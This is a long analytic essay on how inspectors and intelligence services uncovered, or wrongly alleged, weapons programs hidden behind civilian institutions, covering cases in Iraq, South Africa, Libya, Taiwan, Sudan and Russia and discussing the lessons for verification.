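The inspectors established without a confession that Iraq had a hidden program, but they had powers that few governments would accept in peacetime. They could go anywhere at any time and look at anything they thought relevant, and they had a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, helicopters and a resident team in Baghdad. By October 1995 they were monitoring 79 biological sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Although Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, more than four years passed between the ceasefire resolution and its first admission.

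UNMOVIC thought such powers were unlikely to be a model for future inspections. Some of UNSCOM's inspectors agreed, including David Huxsoll, a former chief biological inspector. They told Smithson that an ordinary treaty was very unlikely to allow so many challenge inspections or to be backed by military force.

The work did not have to take four years. UNSCOM paid little attention to Al Hakam in 1992 and 1993, and Iraq's admission came only about nine months after the autumn 1994 review. Several of the best clues predated that review. Inspectors had listed the site's odd features on their first visit, and the sales of growth media dated from 1988. Comparing imports with hospital demand early on could have saved years, but it would still have required foreign governments to open their companies' records and Iraq to let inspectors count its stocks. A suspect state with more allies could have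 prevented both.

In September 1991, the month inspectors first walked through Al Hakam, the American arms control director Ronald Lehman told a BWC conference that the treaty was "not effectively verifiable". Smithson argues that UNSCOM proved views like this wrong. Her case is strong for Al Hakam, because the plant existed only for weapons and its civilian story was an afterthought that failed when inspectors checked it against purchases, design and paperwork.

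The cases of Daura and Al Fudaliyah support the sceptics. Both sites had done real, lawful civilian work for years before Iraq used them for weapons. That use lasted less than a year and required only minor changes. The inspectors had every power they could want at Daura, but they still learned about the weapons work there from Iraq. Iraq's security services also ran several laboratories around Baghdad that neither UN commission knew about, though the Iraq Survey Group could not link these laboratories to military weapons.

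Inspection may have been better at preventing new work than at uncovering old work. Kraatz-Wadsack credits the monitoring of 1995 to 1998 with deterring Iraq from starting again, and nobody has found evidence of banned biological activity in those years. Sanctions and a collapsing economy also discouraged new work, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

### The demolition of Al Hakam and the missing items

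In May and June 1996 Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision. Crews blew up the buildings and equipment and buried what was left. They also destroyed equipment brought in from Daura and Al Fudaliyah and got rid of the remaining growth media. Samples inspectors took from the site's dumps that year contained anthrax spores, five years after the first samples from the plant had shown nothing.

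UNSCOM spared three industrial chillers because Iraq wanted them for hospitals. Iraq then moved one to a factory without giving the required notice, and inspectors had to put a camera on it, according to GlobalSecurity.org's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*.

Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret, which made it almost impossible to prove that they were gone. It first declared 166 biological bombs and later 157. UNSCOM verified the remains of 24. Iraqi excavations in early 2003 raised the total to 128, and the inspectors left the country before anyone found the other 29. The Iraq Survey Group later put the number destroyed at 132 or more. Fragments of up to 25 may therefore still be in the ground, but any agent in them would have decayed long ago.

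Inspectors had good reason not to take Iraq's claims of destruction on trust. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991, when the real number was 83. It inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines. In a material balance, a false entry under "destroyed" can hide a missing item as well as one under "used" can.

The account of bulk agent has similar gaps. Plant staff said they had destroyed it in mid-1991, but they hid how they had moved it around beforehand and kept giving the UN false information until the 2003 invasion. These gaps left room for the mistaken assessments of 2002 and 2003, because analysts could assume that Iraq might still have whatever it had failed to account for.

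A material balance could never have worked for the microbes. Growth media run out with use, but anyone with a single opened vial of microbes can grow as much new stock as they like. UNMOVIC therefore considered it virtually impossible to account for all the seed stocks, the small samples from which production starts. Taha said that she had kept some until early 1992 and then destroyed them, but nobody could verify this. In 2003, the Iraq Survey Group recovered seed stocks that another Iraqi official still had.

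## Four more programs under civilian cover

South Africa, Libya and Taiwan also hid weapons work behind civilian institutions, as did Iraq in its nuclear program, but their legal obligations differed. South Africa had joined the BWC. Taiwan and Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted inspectors. Libya hid its plant even though building it broke no treaty.

### South Africa's private laboratories

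In 1981 South Africa's defence minister approved a chemical and biological weapons program code-named Coast. The country had ratified the BWC in 1975, so the biological part was illegal from the start. No treaty banned making chemical weapons until the CWC, which South Africa signed in January 1993 and which came into force in 1997. The fullest account is *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that draws on interviews with the scientists, seized documents and trial testimony. Gould and Folb had both taken part in the official investigation they describe.

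The army worked through front companies, which are firms that look private but are set up and controlled by a state weapons program. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) did the biological work and animal tests, and Infladel handled the money. Private firms could buy abroad more easily than the army, which mattered to a country under sanctions. They could also pay higher salaries and let their scientists keep in touch with foreign colleagues.

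RRL presented itself as a contract laboratory for medical, farming and veterinary research. About 15 per cent of its projects really were private, and its scientists published some of that work. Delta G made a herbicide for sugar cane. Afrikaans-speaking scientists were a small community, and the two companies' real work was an open secret among them. Outsiders were less likely to notice it. RRL employed 31 technical professionals, and its owners built it in phases so that a high-technology laboratory outside Pretoria would not attract attention. Delta G had 165 staff in 1987, of whom only about 20 were scientists.

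The program could stay small because it was not mainly meant for war. Delta G made tear gas by the ton, and about a ton each of two street drugs, supposedly for crowd control. Apart from the tear gas, Gould and Folb found no evidence that either company made warfare agents on a large scale. RRL's scientists looked for poisons that could kill individual opponents of apartheid and leave no trace at a post-mortem. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes a 1989 RRL "sales list" that included poisoned cigarettes, milk and whisky. Daniel Knobel, the army's surgeon general, who had managed the project, conceded that such a list could not belong to a legitimate defensive program. A material balance like the one that exposed Iraq would probably have revealed nothing at RRL, because poisoning individuals takes very little material.

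American officials had early hints. Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran the project, attended a conference in Texas in 1981 and talked with an American speaker, W. S. Augerson, about Soviet weapons in Angola. Augerson says he reported the conversation to US military medical intelligence, but it showed only that a South African doctor was interested in the subject. A South African intelligence general gave better evidence of suspicion. He recalled that a CIA man asked him in about 1985 or 1986 whether Basson was now the main brain behind such work. Washington did not raise the matter with Pretoria at the time. Gould and Folb could not determine whether Washington was quietly tolerating the program or whether the information never reached decision-makers.

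The American and British ambassadors confronted President F. W. de Klerk on 11 April 1994, according to Gould and Folb, though the Truth and Reconciliation Commission puts the first approach at the end of 1993. Basson had been travelling to Libya, and the two governments feared that he was passing on weapons knowledge. They also objected that South Africa's declaration to other BWC members played down the offensive work. Basson and Knobel said instead that the allies wanted to keep the program from Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which was about to win the country's first democratic election.

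The ambassadors returned on 22 April, and the two governments made a third approach in January 1995. The army then rehired Basson as a cardiologist, largely to bring him back under its control. Foreign experts got a three-day briefing and a visit to the biological site. But South Africa afterwards filed a declaration that still described a defensive program run only from 1987 to 1992, and it repeated that claim in its filings up to 2000. As with Biopreparat, private pressure got foreign experts access to the site but did not produce an honest public account.

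The narcotics police exposed the program by accident. In January 1997 they arrested Basson on suspicion of selling Ecstasy, and soon afterwards investigators found four trunks of project documents at an associate's home. Two years earlier, Basson had told the project's managers that the technical papers no longer existed. In 1996 officials had assured the commission, which was investigating the crimes of the apartheid years, that the program had been defensive and was over. The documents allowed the commission to question scientists about particular experiments. It held public hearings in June and July 1998, although Mandela's government wanted them closed, partly to avoid spreading weapons knowledge and partly to protect relations with countries that might have helped the program.

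In April 2002 a court acquitted Basson on every charge. The judge accepted that military operators had committed murders but did not believe their claim that Basson had supplied the poisons. At a public inquiry in May 2026, the former prosecutor Torie Pretorius blamed the acquittal on the judge's errors, according to Daily Maverick's *Wouter Basson could have been charged for atrocities* (2026). Whether or not Basson was guilty, the trunks and the scientists' testimony are strong evidence of what RRL was for.

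In Project Coast, the secrecy that protected the front companies from outsiders also kept out the state's own auditors, a weakness that the Soviet and Iraqi cases did not show. Delta G's managing director made about 15 million rand when the government privatised the company, and fraud investigators had been looking into the project since 1992. Checks on unexplained wealth and odd privatisations might have led to the laboratories years before the drug arrest did.

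### Libya's pharmaceutical plant at Rabta

Libya started building a chemical plant in 1984 at Rabta, about 65 kilometres south of Tripoli, and described it as a pharmaceutical factory called Pharma-150. No treaty then banned Libya from making chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol, which Libya had joined in 1971, prohibited only their use, and the CWC was still under negotiation. At a Brussels conference in March 1990, speakers were still discussing what governments could do "pending an international treaty", according to the proceedings, Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991).

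Libya therefore needed a cover story to buy equipment and avoid an attack, not to hide a treaty violation. It could not build the plant without foreign companies, and American aircraft had bombed the country in 1986.

Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who owned the West German company Imhausen-Chemie, organised the supplies with Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born businessman. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*, nearly 30 German companies took part, along with Austrian engineers, Swiss banks, and Belgian and French firms. Barbouti's engineering firm in Frankfurt was already helping Iraq build chemical weapons. Some of the goods left Europe under false papers, but many of the sales were legal and required no export licence.

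Imhausen used a separate cover story for its suppliers. According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, several German firms later said they had believed they were equipping a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong, where Imhausen had a trading company that it used to move sensitive goods. Not all of the suppliers can have been deceived. In January 1989 Robert McCartney of the *Washington Post* reported a German magazine's account of an Imhausen manager's statement to criminal investigators. The manager said that a subsidiary of the state-controlled steel group Salzgitter had sold the blueprints knowing that the factory was for Libya and would make highly toxic substances. Although the subsidiary had reason to deny this, the manager also had a motive to spread the blame.

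The deception involved dozens of companies in several countries, which made it hard to keep secret. A West German government report of February 1989 traced warnings about Imhausen and Libya to 1985, about a year after construction began. In the autumn of 1988 the US State Department announced that Libya was able to make chemical weapons and had probably done so. The West German government at first said it had no proof of German involvement, then opened a criminal investigation.

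Outsiders could not freely inspect the plant at Rabta, so American officials checked Libya's claim that it made pharmaceuticals against what they could see and what suppliers had sold. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task* reports three arguments against the claim. William Burns, the American arms control director, said that if the Libyans were telling the truth, Rabta would be "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world". An analyst for the American chemical industry doubted that it made economic sense to build a drug factory in a remote place and sell into an oversupplied market. Intelligence analysts had concluded that the site contained Japanese metal-working machines for making artillery shells or gas canisters.

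The machines were the best evidence, because a drug company has no use for them. The defences were weaker evidence, since a government that had recently been bombed might well put anti-aircraft guns around any expensive factory. The economic argument was also weak, because governments often build unprofitable factories for prestige.

In March 1990, a week after American intelligence reported that the plant was running again, a fire broke out there. JTA's *German Industrialist Charged on Poison Gas Export to Libya* reported at the time that the fire had destroyed the plant and that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, blamed West Germany. Later analysis found that the damage was slight and that Libya, which had earlier hidden what the plant made, had almost certainly staged the fire to make the plant appear destroyed.

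Hippenstiel-Imhausen confirmed this in June 1990, when he admitted his part before a court in Mannheim, which sentenced him to five years in prison. Libya kept claiming that the Rabta plant made pharmaceuticals until it gave up its banned weapons programs in December 2003. It then joined the CWC, declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas it had made at Rabta, and got permission to convert the plant to making real medicines.

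Rabta stayed hidden for a much shorter time than the Soviet sites, mainly because outsiders built it, as they had Iraq's Muthanna. Barbouti worked for both Libya and Iraq, which shows that programs may share middlemen, so investigating one customer can lead to another. But early detection did not stop Libya, because the United States could only publish its evidence and pressure the suppliers. It had no treaty breach to cite and no right to send inspectors.

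### Taiwan's research institute

Taiwan's government began planning for a nuclear weapon after China tested its first in October 1964. In 1968 it opened the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), officially a civilian body for reactor research. The institute stood next to the military's main weapons laboratory, the Chungshan Institute, and the two worked closely together. The civilian purpose was believable because Taiwan was starting to build nuclear power stations and needed engineers to run them.

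Taiwan was also under inspection. In 1970 it ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It lost its United Nations seat to Beijing the next year, but IAEA inspectors kept visiting under an arrangement that included the United States. They applied safeguards, which are the measurements, seals, cameras and visits the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

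INER's most important installation was a Canadian research reactor that started up in 1973. It was the same general type as the reactor India used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Such reactors have ordinary scientific uses, and Taiwan had declared this one. To get plutonium for a bomb, Taiwan would also have needed a plant to separate it from the used fuel. These plants had a civilian justification too, since several countries were then planning to recycle plutonium in power stations.

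American diplomats in Taipei were reporting signs of a weapons project by 1966, two years before INER opened. In the early 1970s the United States talked West Germany out of selling Taiwan a plutonium separation plant. In 1976 it got Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, to promise that Taiwan would not separate plutonium, and the next year it made INER give up a laboratory where it could have done so. The United States had much more influence over Taiwan than over the Soviet Union or Iraq, because Taiwan depended on it for reactor fuel and defence.

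The pressure closed the installations that Americans could see, but it did not end the government's interest. During the 1980s, scientists at INER and the Chungshan Institute continued to work on weapon design, much of it on computers. They seem to have wanted the ability to build a bomb within months of an order. This was standby capacity, like that of the Soviet plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, but it consisted largely of knowledge. Inspectors could not find it by accounting for nuclear material, because computer simulations use none.

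Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel with an American doctorate, was INER's deputy director. He had been giving the CIA information for several years when the agency took him and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died within days. The United States confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui, with what it knew and demanded that the work stop. Taiwan shut down the research reactor that year, sent its heavy water back to the United States and closed the remaining laboratories.

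Chang later said that he had feared what ambitious politicians might do with a bomb, and that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had also affected him. A Taiwanese historian published long interviews with him in 2016. Many people in Taiwan still regard him as a traitor who took away the island's best protection against China, while others think a bomb would have provoked an attack. Chang had reasons to present his choice in a good light, but other evidence supports the main facts. The shutdown is documented, and the published diary of Hau Pei-tsun, then chief of Taiwan's general staff, also describes the confrontation with the Americans.

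Confirmation came more than twenty years after the first suspicion, even though the institute was small, inspectors visited it and a powerful ally was watching closely. The Americans were suspicious but lacked proof that the work had resumed after 1977, which a senior insider could provide. Pasechnik provided similar evidence about Biopreparat the following year. The dispute with Moscow went on for years, whereas Taiwan stopped within months because it depended on American support.

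How far Taiwan broke the NPT is debatable, because the treaty forbids a state to manufacture a nuclear weapon but does not define when research becomes manufacture, and Taiwan never built a weapon. A rule against possessing a finished product has a similar gap, since it does not cover anyone who stops just short of finishing one.

### Iraq's nuclear work beside the inspected buildings

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it all there. In other buildings at the same centre, Iraqi scientists were working out how to enrich uranium for a bomb.

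Israel had suspected Iraq of seeking nuclear weapons since the 1970s, and in June 1981 its aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha before it could start up. The attack drew attention to reactors and plutonium. Within about a year, Iraq had begun a secret program to enrich uranium under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. This choice helped hide the program, because foreign analysts were watching for purchases of more modern equipment and did not expect anyone to return to the older method. Iraq developed the process at Tuwaitha and started building production plants at undeclared sites elsewhere.

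The inspectors missed this because of their rules. The standard safeguards agreement dated from the early 1970s, when West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to protect their nuclear companies from intrusive visits. Inspectors therefore measured declared material at agreed points in declared buildings. At Tuwaitha this meant a few buildings in a complex of dozens. In principle the agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to search for a secret plant, and it had no intelligence of its own about where to look.

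Iraq did forbidden work even in buildings that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected. Its scientists secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. This was far too little for a weapon, but it gave them practice in the method.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make one bomb from the enriched fuel the agency was checking. It planned to take the fuel between inspections. In November 1990 inspectors visited again and correctly reported that none was missing. The war began two months later and interrupted the plan. The inspectors could confirm that the fuel was there, but not what Iraq intended to do with it after they left.

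Confirmation took only a few months after Iraq lost the war. The ceasefire terms allowed the IAEA to search anywhere, with UNSCOM's help. In the spring of 1991 an Iraqi engineer who had fled told American officials about the enrichment work, and satellite pictures showed Iraqi crews moving large, unfamiliar discs. In late June inspectors chased a convoy leaving a military base near Fallujah and photographed the equipment on the trucks while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In early July Iraq admitted to the enrichment program but said it was peaceful. That September inspectors found bomb design papers in a Baghdad building. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days.

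In this case each source supplied something the others could not. The insider, an engineer, explained what the discs were, satellite pictures showed where they had gone, and inspectors obtained evidence that other governments could examine for themselves. It also helped that an electromagnetic separator several metres across, unlike a fermenter, has few innocent uses.

### From declared material to undeclared sites

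The IAEA had been certifying that Iraq's nuclear accounts were honest while Iraq built a weapons program next to the sites being inspected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) concludes that this failure led governments to greatly strengthen nuclear verification. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and required states to report new nuclear plants at the design stage. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, where its measurements did not match the declared history of the plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

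The main reform came in May 1997, when the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign to supplement its existing agreement. Inspectors had previously checked whether all the declared material was accounted for. Under the protocol, they also check whether the state's nuclear activity makes sense as a whole and whether anything is missing from its declaration.

| | Standard agreement as applied before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
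|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also research without nuclear material, the making of key equipment, certain exports, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on the site and, to resolve questions, other locations |
| Notice | Mostly scheduled visits | Usually 24 hours; as little as two hours for buildings on a site where inspectors are already present |
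| Main evidence | Measurements and records of declared material | Also dust and soil samples, satellite pictures, trade data and tips from governments |

Two of these changes would have made it much harder for Iraq to use Tuwaitha as it did. Iraq would have had to explain the purpose of every building there, and inspectors could have entered one at two hours' notice. Wiping surfaces for traces of uranium would also have helped, because enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. Inspectors would still have needed a tip-off to find the production plants away from Tuwaitha.

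Baker reports that the older system failed several times to detect undeclared plants, although others discovered those programs, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. The combination of the standard agreement and the protocol has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but a successful deception would not be known. The agency still depends on national intelligence services for many of its leads to secret sites, and those services decide what to share. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to sign it.

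## False alarms and unsettled accusations

Because weapons programs can look like lawful work, outsiders can mistake lawful work for a weapons program. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, partly to remove biological weapons that Iraq had got rid of more than ten years earlier.

### How gaps in Iraq's accounts became weapons

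UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and for nearly four years no outsider could check what its plants were doing. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. They judged that most parts of the program were "larger and more advanced than they were before the Gulf war".

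Iraq's earlier deception made new accusations easy to believe, and Iraq could not prove that its old weapons were gone. It admitted making 8,500 litres of anthrax, but UNSCOM had calculated that its plants could have made 25,000. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, gave both figures to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The UNSCOM estimate did not show that Iraq had produced that much, or that any of it still existed. Nine days later Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, warned the Council about a similar gap in the chemical accounts: "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He added that nobody could exclude the possibility either.

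Repairs at civilian plants added to the suspicion. In September 2002 a British government dossier listed several "facilities of concern", including the Daura vaccine plant, another vaccine institute and a castor-oil factory. The concern about Daura was reasonable given its history, but a vaccine plant also has a civilian use in any country that keeps cattle.

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. They found no evidence of a revived program. Their findings changed few minds in Washington or London, where officials remembered that Al Hakam had passed its first tests. But these officials gave hundreds of visits as little weight as that one misleading result, so no inspection result could count in Iraq's favour.

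### An informant nobody had checked

The gaps and the repaired plants were grounds for suspicion, but the claim that Iraq was producing agents came mainly from one man, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build germ factories on trucks. American officials, who knew him as Curveball, circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, although the Germans would not let them question him. His story explained why satellites had found no factory. It also matched what Iraqi officials had told UNSCOM, that Iraq had once considered mobile plants.

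A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the failure in 2005. Three other informants had seemed to support Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but nobody connected the warning with his earlier report, and both the October estimate and Powell's speech relied on him. Curveball had also described trucks driving in and out of a building near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed a wall across the route. Analysts suggested Iraq had put up the wall to fool satellites. In the autumn of 2002, a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be inventing things. CIA officials later disagreed about who had passed this warning on.

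After the war, American investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started working on the trucks. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how political leaders used them.

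The error persisted after the invasion. In April and May 2003, coalition forces found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes. On 28 May, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence yet of a hidden biological program. The day before, a team of technical experts who had examined the trailers in Iraq had reported the opposite conclusion.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

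The Iraq Survey Group could search a conquered country and question its captured officials, so its failure to find something is much stronger evidence of absence than UNMOVIC's. In *Biological Warfare*, it judged that Iraq had abandoned the program in late 1995 because discovery would have ruined Iraq's chance of getting sanctions lifted. It found no sign that Saddam's office even discussed biological weapons from the mid-1990s on. It also found no mobile factories, no documents about them and no witness who confirmed them, and it had "severe doubts" about the source of the claim. The two trailers were almost certainly designed to produce hydrogen and would have been impractical for making germ weapons.

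Some of what the Survey Group did find would have looked damning to an outside analyst. Until the invasion, a research centre at Tuwaitha was developing growth media and working on biopesticide and single-cell protein, the two products Iraq had used as cover at Al Hakam. The Survey Group found no evidence that any of this was meant to support a weapons program, but it judged that Iraq could have restarted an elementary one within weeks or months. The pre-war analysts were therefore right about Iraq's capacity to make such weapons but wrong that it was making them.

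They were also right that Iraq was hiding things. Its officials misled the UN up to the war, and its intelligence service had tested poisons on people until the mid-1990s. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. A government may have several secrets, so catching it in a lie does not show which one it is protecting.

### The soil outside Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, killing a watchman. Two weeks earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. American officials said the factory was linked to the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to making a chemical used in nerve gas production.

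Their main physical evidence was soil that a CIA agent had collected the previous December, about 20 metres outside the plant. A laboratory reported that the soil contained a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX. Officials said the chemical had no commercial use, but outside chemists questioned this and suggested that traces of a pesticide could produce the same test result. Even a correct result would not have shown that the chemical came from inside the factory, and the agency had not collected a second sample.

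The rest of the case against the plant was soon discredited. Officials had said that they knew of no medicines made at Al-Shifa, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of human and veterinary drugs and had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. Salah Idris had bought the plant in March 1998, three months after the agent took the sample, and American officials did not know he owned it when they chose the target. The US Treasury froze his bank deposits, then released them in 1999 after he sued. A chemist found no trace of the suspect chemical in samples from the ruins, which is useful evidence even though Idris paid for the tests.

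President Clinton and several of his advisers continued to defend the strike. The 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Sudan had asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the idea. Its opposition is hard to justify, because investigators could have checked the plant's equipment and records.

### An island laboratory in Russia

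The Iraqi and Sudanese cases suggest how to test an unresolved accusation. An assessor should ask who saw the evidence firsthand and whether apparently separate reports originate with the same person. The assessor should also ask whether the same facts would be likely if the site were innocent, and whether the accused could produce anything that would clear it.

In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service, the HUR, accused Russia of running a secret biological laboratory on Lisiy Island, in a reservoir north-west of Moscow. Mukhina (2026), in *Intelligence*, reported the accusation on 22 August. Officially, the site is the civilian Center for Experimental Physiology, which belongs to Russia's Federal Medical-Biological Agency and studies diseases of domestic animals. According to NV's *HUR* (2026), the service believes the laboratory works for the defence ministry and may be doing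 weapons research.

Ukraine is at war with Russia, which gives the HUR an obvious motive, so independent reporting matters. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, an investigation the American-funded broadcaster published on 3 September, found that the closed site is affiliated with an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. A Ukrainian summary, Бордовський's (2026) *У Росії на секретному острові створили центр для роботи з небезпечними вірусами*, identifies the director as Vladimir Maksimov, who once ran a military virology centre. He came from the defence ministry's 48th Central Research Institute, which now runs the old military laboratories at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The investigation makes a military connection much more credible, but the claim about weapons still comes from Ukraine, as RFE/RL's Russian-language version,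 Радио Свобода's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, makes clear.

The HUR's other arguments vary in quality. Its spokesman, Andrii Cherniak, called an island an unusual place even for work on pathogens, but the United States, Germany and Denmark have all put animal disease laboratories on islands because water helps keep infections away from farms. The air defences are also weak evidence, as they were at Rabta in Libya. A country under drone attack protects many kinds of site. Cherniak also said that reconstruction began at nearly the same time as work at the 48th Institute and drew on the same funding program. Shared funding would be a real link if documents confirmed it, but the timing means little, because Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка*, a Russian investigation, describes large renovations at most of the country's chemical and biological defence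 institutes after President Putin signed a new strategy in 2016.

A job advertisement from May 2026 gives more reason for suspicion. The agency wanted a laboratory assistant to work on the island with pathogens from all four Russian danger groups, including the one for the deadliest contagious diseases. Work on brucellosis and tuberculosis, two of the animal diseases that the centre officially studies, does not require handling all four groups. This is the same kind of mismatch as the expensive air filters at Al Hakam, although the agency may have copied a standard phrase into the advertisement.

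Even proof that the laboratory worked for the army would not establish a treaty violation, because the BWC permits defensive research. Russia could reduce suspicion by declaring the centre's military role, publishing its work and admitting visitors. A refusal would justify more scrutiny but would not prove a violation.

The US government makes a broader accusation. Since 2021 the State Department's annual compliance reports have stated that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the treaty, and Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over plague pathogen bioweapon research* (2026) still reported the charge in October 2026. The public reports cite Russia's incomplete account of what happened to the Soviet program but give little evidence of current weapons work. American agencies were broadly right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about Iraq, so conclusions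 they publish without the evidence deserve attention but not full confidence.

### A death at the Irkutsk plague institute

A 28-year-old laboratory technician at the Anti-Plague Institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, entered hospital with pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died a few days later. Meduza's *Hospitals in Irkutsk impose quarantines* (2026) describes the confusion that followed. Some media reports said she had broken a test tube containing plague bacteria, while others said she had caught plague in Thailand. The head of a neighbouring region wrote about "the woman who died of plague", then changed this to "may have died". One town deleted a notice telling people not to travel to the place where she died, and a national television channel deleted five posts.

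The Russian health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, attributed the death to "pneumonia of unknown cause". It said that tests had found none of the microbes she worked with and that the institute had recorded no accident. Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026) reports that on 8 October the regional governor gave the cause as community-acquired pneumonia. The term means pneumonia caught outside hospital and does not identify the microbe.

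The authorities had meanwhile isolated about 200 people, so they took the possibility of a dangerous infection seriously, but a careful health service would isolate people even before it had test results. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked Russia what had caused the pneumonia, which pathogen had prompted the measures, and whether a second employee was ill, according to Open Magazine's *WHO Says Russia Reports No Plague Cases in Irkutsk* (2026). The governor's statement did not include any of this information.

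People suspected weapons work partly because the anti-plague institutes once supported the Soviet weapons program, as *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) notes. But the institutes also have a lawful reason to keep plague bacteria, because the disease is endemic among wild mammals in Siberia, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (2026). A broken test tube, if there was one, would be evidence of a laboratory accident and perhaps of a cover-up, but almost no evidence of weapons work. At Sverdlovsk the victims were downwind of a military base, but nothing of that kind connects the Irkutsk death with the army.

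### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the Pentagon was funding a network of biological weapons laboratories there. Its defence ministry published lists of microbes that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed when the war began, along with contracts and papers on diseases carried by birds and bats.

Part of the claim was true and had never been secret. Since 2005, an American program originally set up to secure leftover Soviet weapons had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites. Some of them kept dangerous microbes, as public health laboratories do. The WHO said it had advised Ukraine to destroy such samples so they could not escape if fighting damaged a building. Biologists who read the Russian lists, including some Russians, said the lists described ordinary collections.

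The Soviet Union used real public health work as cover for weapons work, so the American explanation needs testing. The published documents do little to support Russia's accusation, because a disease laboratory with no weapons program would have nearly all of them. Russia has not presented a weapon, a plant for producing agent in quantity, or an insider who worked on either. American officials may still have explained the program badly, or some laboratories may have had poor security.

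The treaty's procedures did not resolve the dispute. Russia called a meeting of BWC members in September 2022, which ended without agreement. It then became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The vote shows that Russia had persuaded few governments, but it was not a finding about the laboratories.

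The accusation resurfaced on 12 June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced a release of documents. Russian state media treated it as support for their claims. Her office's statement, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), alleges that the United States funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries and that officials hid this. It adds that one laboratory in Ukraine "likely housed dangerous pathogens" and was vulnerable to Russian attack or seizure. It does not allege that Ukraine or the United States made biological weapons.

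The documents add little. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found no reference in them to 120 laboratories or to experiments that make microbes more dangerous. Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence program, describes four slides, none from a finished intelligence report, and says that two came directly from a Russian briefing. If so, Russian media were citing Russia's own material as American confirmation. The newsletter is not neutral, because the program's director has published rebuttals of the Russian charges, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the slides.

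| Case | Documented | Inferred | Only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisiy Island | New laboratory under a civilian agency, closed to the public | Work for the defence ministry, from the director's career and the reported funding | Weapons research |
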